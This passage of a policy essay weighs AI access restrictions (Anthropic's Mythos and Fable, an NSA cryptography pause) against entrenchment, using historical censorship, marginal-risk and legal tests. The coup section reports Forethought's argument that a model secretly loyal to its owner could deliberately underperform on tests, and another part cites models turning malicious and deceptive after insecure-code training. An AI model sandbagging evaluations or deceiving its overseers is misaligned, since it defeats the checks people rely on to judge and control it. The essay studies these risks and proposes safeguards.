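On 6 October, Anthropic widened access to its own restricted models by opening an expanded verification programme with three tiers, so that security teams could apply for the level of access that suited their work. Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

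Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 continued this division, again as one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is fairer than an invitation list because a small hospital's security team can at least apply. But RUSI's earlier questions about tiers still apply: who sets them, on what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do.

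### Fixing the software instead

The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but opposes it as a long-term policy. It expects other companies to build similar models soon, and cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind. It fears that limits on access will give a few companies and agencies more power while drawing money and attention away from making software and networks safer. For example, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main civilian cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

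Anthropic agrees with much of this. A head start helps little if nobody fixes the flaws in time, and Anthropic wrote in its June update that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws Mythos found was now the hard part.

Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws and fix the same share of the remaining ones each month. The table shows how many are left when attackers get a similar model.

| Length of head start | Flaws left if defenders fix 20% a month | Flaws left if they fix 40% a month |
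|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5,120 | 2,160 |
| 6 months | 2,620 | 470 |
| 12 months | 690 | 20 |

With a six-month head start, doubling the repair rate from 20 to 40 per cent a month helps slightly more than doubling the head start to twelve months. The example leaves out new flaws and treats all flaws as equally dangerous. In practice, defenders would fix the worst flaws first, so even a short head start is more valuable than the table suggests.

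Rivals may well have caught up sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected. Axios reported in late June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, that two evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models at cybersecurity. RUSI thought closed models still had an advantage at the hardest kinds of exploitation.

Stimson's case for resilience is stronger than its case against restriction. Anthropic can run its classifiers without drawing on the government's security budget, so restriction and resilience need not compete for money. Publishing a Mythos-class model before companies had fixed their systems would help small defenders, but attackers would get it on the same day. The June order tried both to restrict access and to strengthen defenses. It created a clearinghouse to help companies and agencies find flaws and distribute repairs, which Stimson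 wrongly describes as a body for screening models before release. But the order's measures will achieve little if the agencies responsible for the repairs lose staff and funds.

### The cryptography dispute

By the end of 2026, some officials wanted to limit what developers did with their own models. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the American standards, but expected the attack to improve.

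Other discoveries remained secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that American officials had urged a faster switch to newer systems because of unpublished findings about cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the government about weaknesses they had found.

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were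 adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The short-term case for secrecy is strong, because anyone who learned of a serious weakness might be able to read private messages or steal money before banks and software companies could replace the code. Security researchers often delay publication for this reason. But the NSA has mixed interests, because a weakness that others don't know about could help it spy on foreigners. Under the June order, its director also decides which models are covered.

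A pause in research would restrict much more than a delay in publication, because it could also stop work that makes encryption safer, such as three of Anthropic's four lattice papers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

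## How to tell a safety restriction from entrenchment

The NSA may have had several reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Outsiders can't tell which mattered most, and the officials themselves may disagree. Knowing their motives wouldn't settle much, because a rule made for selfish reasons can still prevent real harm, and officials with sincere motives can make a rule that leaves them very hard to remove. Looking at a rule's design and effects is more useful.

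### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known account of mixed motives is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) by Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed American regulations in the late 1970s. He recalls expecting companies to oppose expensive rules, but some were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

He compared these companies to the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they worried about alcohol. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same laws because they had no legal competition on Sundays. Regulators were content too, because the laws were easy to administer.

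Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but it has held up well. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who served under several administrations, finds the pattern everywhere, though the winning moral argument changes with the administration. The stated reasons for American chip controls changed similarly, from Chinese weapons in 2022 to American "technological superiority" in 2026.

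In AI, one company can be both the Baptist, who supports a restriction on principle, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. Anthropic warns that powerful models are dangerous, and it also loses customers to free ones. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses it of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. The other side has financial interests too. Nvidia signed a letter against broad limits on such models, and it sells chips to the people who run them. Rejecting every position that has selfish supporters would mean rejecting both of these, and it wouldn't show whether the models are dangerous.

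The theory is better at predicting which rules will last. Yandle thought large-scale deregulation would be rare as long as the people who support rules on moral grounds and the people who profit from them voted together. A restriction that makes money for somebody can therefore remain after the danger that justified it has passed.

### Dangerous compared with what?

A restriction prevents little harm if people can do the same harm just as easily by other means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply this idea to open-weight models. They define a model's *marginal risk* as the extra danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow:

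marginal risk = danger with the release − danger without it

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six-step method. An assessor describes the threat, the existing danger and the existing defences, then gives evidence of the added danger, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states what remains uncertain.

The same steps work for a closed model, such as Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The threat was that foreign attackers would use Amazon's bypass of the safeguards to find software flaws. Attackers could already use other models, which Anthropic said found the same flaws, and software companies could already repair the flaws they knew about, so this bypass appears to have added little danger. The main uncertainty was whether someone would find a worse one.

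Few assessments are this complete. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on seven kinds of misuse did not clearly measure the added risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. Missing evidence doesn't mean the risk is low, and even a good assessment goes out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues gave automated detection of software flaws as an example of low added risk, but anyone assessing a model as capable as Claude Mythos would have to repeat the analysis.

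The main problem with marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 5 per cent to the danger from the models already available. Ten releases that each add the full 5 per cent raise the danger by 63 per cent, and twenty raise it by 165 per cent, although every release passed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if developers also count models they expect competitors to release, each may be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

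Governments could use two baselines. To decide whether the total danger has become too high, they should measure it from a fixed date and set an absolute limit. If they only compare each new model with what attackers can already get, they may never act. They should still make that comparison when deciding whether to restrict a particular model, because otherwise they may restrict it to no effect.

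### Would a milder rule work?

When rulers reject a milder rule that would be just as safe, they either want the extra power the stricter rule gives them or don't mind having it. For example, a walled city that banned private stores of gunpowder could have let its militia captains keep their powder in a stone building outside the walls. This would have prevented the same explosions without disarming the only people able to remove its council.

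American courts apply a version of this test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, explains that such a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, though not perfectly. It may not restrict much more speech than necessary, or much less. The rule against restricting too little helps detect entrenchment, because a government that restricts a critic's dangerous model but not a friend's equally dangerous one probably has some purpose other than safety.

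Nobody knows whether a milder rule would have worked until someone tries it, and with a very dangerous technology a failed trial could be a disaster. Judges often defer to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, reasoning that any help strengthens a group's violent side. That reasoning could justify restricting almost anything. Mark and Scher think it would support limits on dangerous open-weight models.

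Training a model to follow a narrow rule can also have wide effects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. They also note that safety training can worsen a model's political bias. A law that mentions only biological weapons might therefore unintentionally change how a model discusses an election.

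### Published criteria

The European Union's AI Act and the American executive order of 2 June 2026 both give officials a way to examine powerful models. According to RUSI, Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the EU's AI Office demand information and documents from developers and evaluate their models, either itself or through independent experts. A developer can read these articles in advance and object if officials exceed them. The American order's threshold is secret, so a developer can't check whether officials have applied it correctly.

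The EU's published system is also more demanding than the American one, because the EU's powers are compulsory and the American process is officially voluntary. But the EU's rules aren't always clear. Its Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. A vague published rule can leave officials almost as free as a secret one, as Locke complained about the English ban on "offensive" books.

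Publishing a threshold also makes it easier to evade, as Nvidia showed with its H20 chip. But officials could publish which harms they are worried about, how capable a model must be to fall under the restriction, and who decides, while keeping the test questions secret. If a developer challenged the result, a judge with a security clearance could review the questions.

### A day in court

American law on film censorship has unusually precise rules for this kind of challenge. A cinema owner named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices overturned his conviction and set three conditions for licensing films:

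- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law doesn't protect it.
- Before the court decides, the censor can hold the film back only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must reach a final decision quickly.

The justices thought a censor would care less about free expression than a court would, because a censor's job is to censor. Maryland's record supported this view, since the state's highest court had reversed the censorship board in every reported case. Few cinema owners would pay for a long lawsuit over one film, so in practice the board's decision was usually final.

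Mark and Scher add a fourth requirement, that a licensing scheme for speech must have clear standards for approval. In *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, an American government body, writes that the Court's decisions have generally moved toward strict procedural protection for all forms of communication. There is an exception for rules that regulate only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content.

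Whether any of this applies to AI models is unsettled. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a government can restrict weights because of what they do, since they generally express nothing. Another Lawfare article argues nearly the opposite, that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing scheme should include the protections whether or not weights are speech. This is the most sensible position, because officials can misuse a power to refuse licences for chips or medicines as easily as one for films.

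The protections would be harder to apply to AI than to films. Mark and Scher favour a system in which developers must show that a model is safe before they release it, but the film cases put the burden of proof on the government. A system could combine the two by requiring the developer to provide the evidence and the government to justify a refusal in court. That might still fail to protect the public if the danger were serious but speculative, because the government would have little evidence to show a judge.

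Courts are also slow. In the only Maryland case with a recorded timetable, the film's distributor took six months to win its final appeal, while the Fable shutdown lasted 18 days. But courts can move faster when the law requires it. The justices praised a New York procedure for allegedly obscene books that provided a hearing within a day of the two sides setting out their cases and a ruling within two days of the hearing.

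### An expiry date

Freedman's "shortest fixed period" is an expiry clause on a small scale. A whole law can also expire, as England's Licensing Act did in 1695 when the Commons would not renew it. An expiry date is most valuable when Baptists and bootleggers support the same rule. It requires them to win a vote to keep the rule, whereas their opponents would otherwise have to win one to repeal it.

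Legislators can renew a law out of habit, though, and a danger doesn't disappear because a date has passed. An AI company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but can't take back published weights. A limit on hosted access can therefore safely have an automatic end date, while a limit on publishing dangerous weights should probably end only after a new assessment. Someone other than the company that benefits from the limit should do that assessment, because the company could keep putting it off.

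### Rules that exempt their makers

A restriction gives the people who made it less of an advantage over everyone else if it also binds them. England's game laws let the gentry keep their guns, and the nuclear powers kept their own bombs while restricting other countries. Equal access to a dangerous AI model is often impossible, because somebody has to test the model and fix the software it can break. In those cases, the people who made the restriction can still accept outside supervision of how they use their own access.

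Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use it to seize a government, even in an established democracy.

They assume that AI will surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computers. They think this could plausibly happen within five or ten years, and that companies might be able to run millions of copies by 2030. Mythos partly meets the assumption about attacking computers, but it doesn't show that AI can outmanoeuvre politicians or design an army.

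They accept that such abilities would not make a coup easy if everyone had them, because rival groups could keep one another in check. The danger comes from a large gap in abilities between groups, which they expect for two reasons. First, fewer organisations may be able to compete as training gets more expensive, AI speeds up the leading company's research, and governments merge projects for security. Second, fewer people inside each organisation may have full access. Companies will restrict dangerous abilities for good reasons, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster, or a head of state could demand one for national security. Companies will also need fewer human researchers with access once AI does most of the research.

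Competition between developers has so far been stronger than this argument implies, as rapid Chinese progress in cybersecurity shows. The argument about access inside companies is harder to dismiss, though at Anthropic the group with privileged access included researchers as well as executives.

Even a short delay could matter if progress became very fast. If the amount of useful work a system can do doubles every *T* months, a group that gets each system *d* months early has an advantage of

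advantage = 2^(*d*/*T*)

If a group has a six-month head start, its systems can do 1.4 times as much as everyone else's when capabilities double every 12 months, 4 times as much when they double every three months, and 64 times as much when they double every month. A delay that is harmless today could therefore become dangerous if progress speeds up, even if the rule stays the same.

The plotters might also be able to hide their lead. Forethought notes that in 2025 nobody had to disclose the capabilities of models used only inside a company, and that a model secretly loyal to its owner could deliberately do badly on tests.

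In the last step, the plotters turn their lead into power. They could hack a country's autonomous weapons, secretly build their own, or use AI advice to win elections and weaken courts. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their plotters kept other forces from intervening. Hacking would work only against an army that relied heavily on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 no army relied on them enough. Winning elections and weakening courts doesn't require such weapons, but it does require many officials to cooperate, unless AI has replaced them.

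Exclusive access would clearly make a coup easier if all these things happened, but several of them may not. The argument matters for judging safety restrictions because the restrictions themselves help create the gap.

### Sharing dangerous abilities

Forethought wants developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to have outside auditors check them for secret loyalties. It says companies should log and review how people use their models, and have security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from getting a model without these safeguards. It also says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Governments should avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

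Forethought recommends different access rules for different AI abilities. Few people should be able to use AI for military research, and several government bodies should monitor that use. Cyber abilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems, then more widely once they have fixed the most important flaws. Employees and auditors should be able to use the best tools for AI research. The public should normally have the best tools for strategy, but if that is too dangerous, auditors and all political parties should have them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but thinks they would still stop people who would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

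Forethought doesn't say how many users, how long a delay or how large a lead separates a responsible limited release from dangerous exclusivity. Project Glasswing had features of both. Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first and then to more of them, much as Forethought recommends. But a private company was also deciding who could use an ability that Forethought lists among those that could help with a coup.

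It does give part of an answer, since it describes one holder as far more dangerous than several and recommends that more than one party monitor the use. Glasswing had about 200 organisations by June, but they all depended on Anthropic and all lost the model on 12 June. A better measure than the number of users is therefore how many organisations could keep using a comparable model if one company or government cut them off.

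The advice on cyber abilities also suggests testing whether access widens as defences improve. Anthropic has passed this test so far by adding partners and then letting other security teams apply. But a company could keep passing it while always reserving its newest model for a favoured few, leaving everyone else one generation behind. Defences against some threats, such as new weapons, may also improve so slowly that waiting for them would mean restricting access indefinitely.

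### Three restrictions compared

The table applies the tests to England's press licensing law, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the American letter that led Anthropic to shut down its best models.

| Test | Licensing Act, 1662 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it prevent much added danger? | Doubtful: banned texts still circulated by hand and from abroad | Yes: nothing else available to most states is as destructive | Little, on the public evidence |
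| Is it the mildest rule that works? | No: printers could have answered for books after publication | Mostly: it allows civilian nuclear technology under inspection | Probably not: it covered all foreigners, and a new classifier blocked the bypass |
| Does it bind its makers? | No: the government and bishops chose the licensers | Partly: the five may not pass on bombs, but keep their own | No: federal agencies were among the first to regain Mythos |
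| Are there published criteria and an appeal? | Published but vague, with no appeal to a court | Published, with no appeal against the 1967 cut-off date | No published criteria; a customer had to sue |
| Does it expire? | Yes, and this ended it | It could have in 1995, but members extended it indefinitely | No date; officials lifted it but can reimpose it |
| Does access widen? | No: it capped the number of master printers | For civilian technology, but never for weapons | Yes, in stages, with American organisations first |

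Counting how many tests each restriction passes would be misleading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does badly on equality and appeal, but it deals with by far the greatest danger of the three. The Licensing Act had the best expiry clause but was still mainly a way to control what people read. The June directive did poorly on most of the tests, but it applied to Fable for only 18 days, so it did less lasting damage than its design might have allowed.

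The test of added danger should come first, because fair procedure can't justify a restriction that prevents hardly any harm. If a restriction prevents a great deal of harm, the other tests show how to make it less entrenching without giving up the protection. For example, the nuclear powers could have accepted inspections and a timetable for disarmament. The American government could have told Anthropic which flaw to fix, set an end date, and let a judge review the evidence in private.

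The comparison is a little unfair to the directive, because officials had to act within days while diplomats negotiated the treaty for years. Most members also joined the treaty voluntarily and any can leave, whereas nobody asked Anthropic's foreign customers for consent.

### When the tests are wrong

A good safety restriction can fail nearly all of these tests. In 1940 physicists in the United States, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding research that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important paper they withheld showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Publication might have changed the German programme significantly, according to a history of American secrecy quoted by Mark and Scher. The physicists had no published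 criteria, appeals or expiry date, and announcing any would have told the Germans what to look for.

Germany might have failed anyway, and these scientists were withholding their own work and giving up public credit for it. That is a much smaller power than stopping other people from publishing. In 1979 an American court stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Officials who ask for secrecy should at least have to show someone independent that the information isn't already public.

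The opposite mistake is to approve a rule because its procedure is good. In an example Yandle gives, London's weavers got a clause into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions as theirs. The rule was public and applied to everyone, including the weavers. But the weavers already made cloth that size, so only their competitors had to change.

An AI law could also entrench the largest companies, even if its procedures were fair. Suppose it requires every developer of a powerful model to spend $100 million on safety tests, with clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. The largest companies could easily afford this, but a university or a new company could not compete. The law might still be worthwhile if the tests prevented disasters, but fair procedures would not show that they did. Legislators would need to ask who can afford to comply, and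 whether cheaper tests or public money for smaller developers would give the same protection.

Wrongly rejecting a safety restriction may be impossible to correct, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A restriction accepted by mistake is easier to undo, but only while someone outside the group it favours still has the power to end it.
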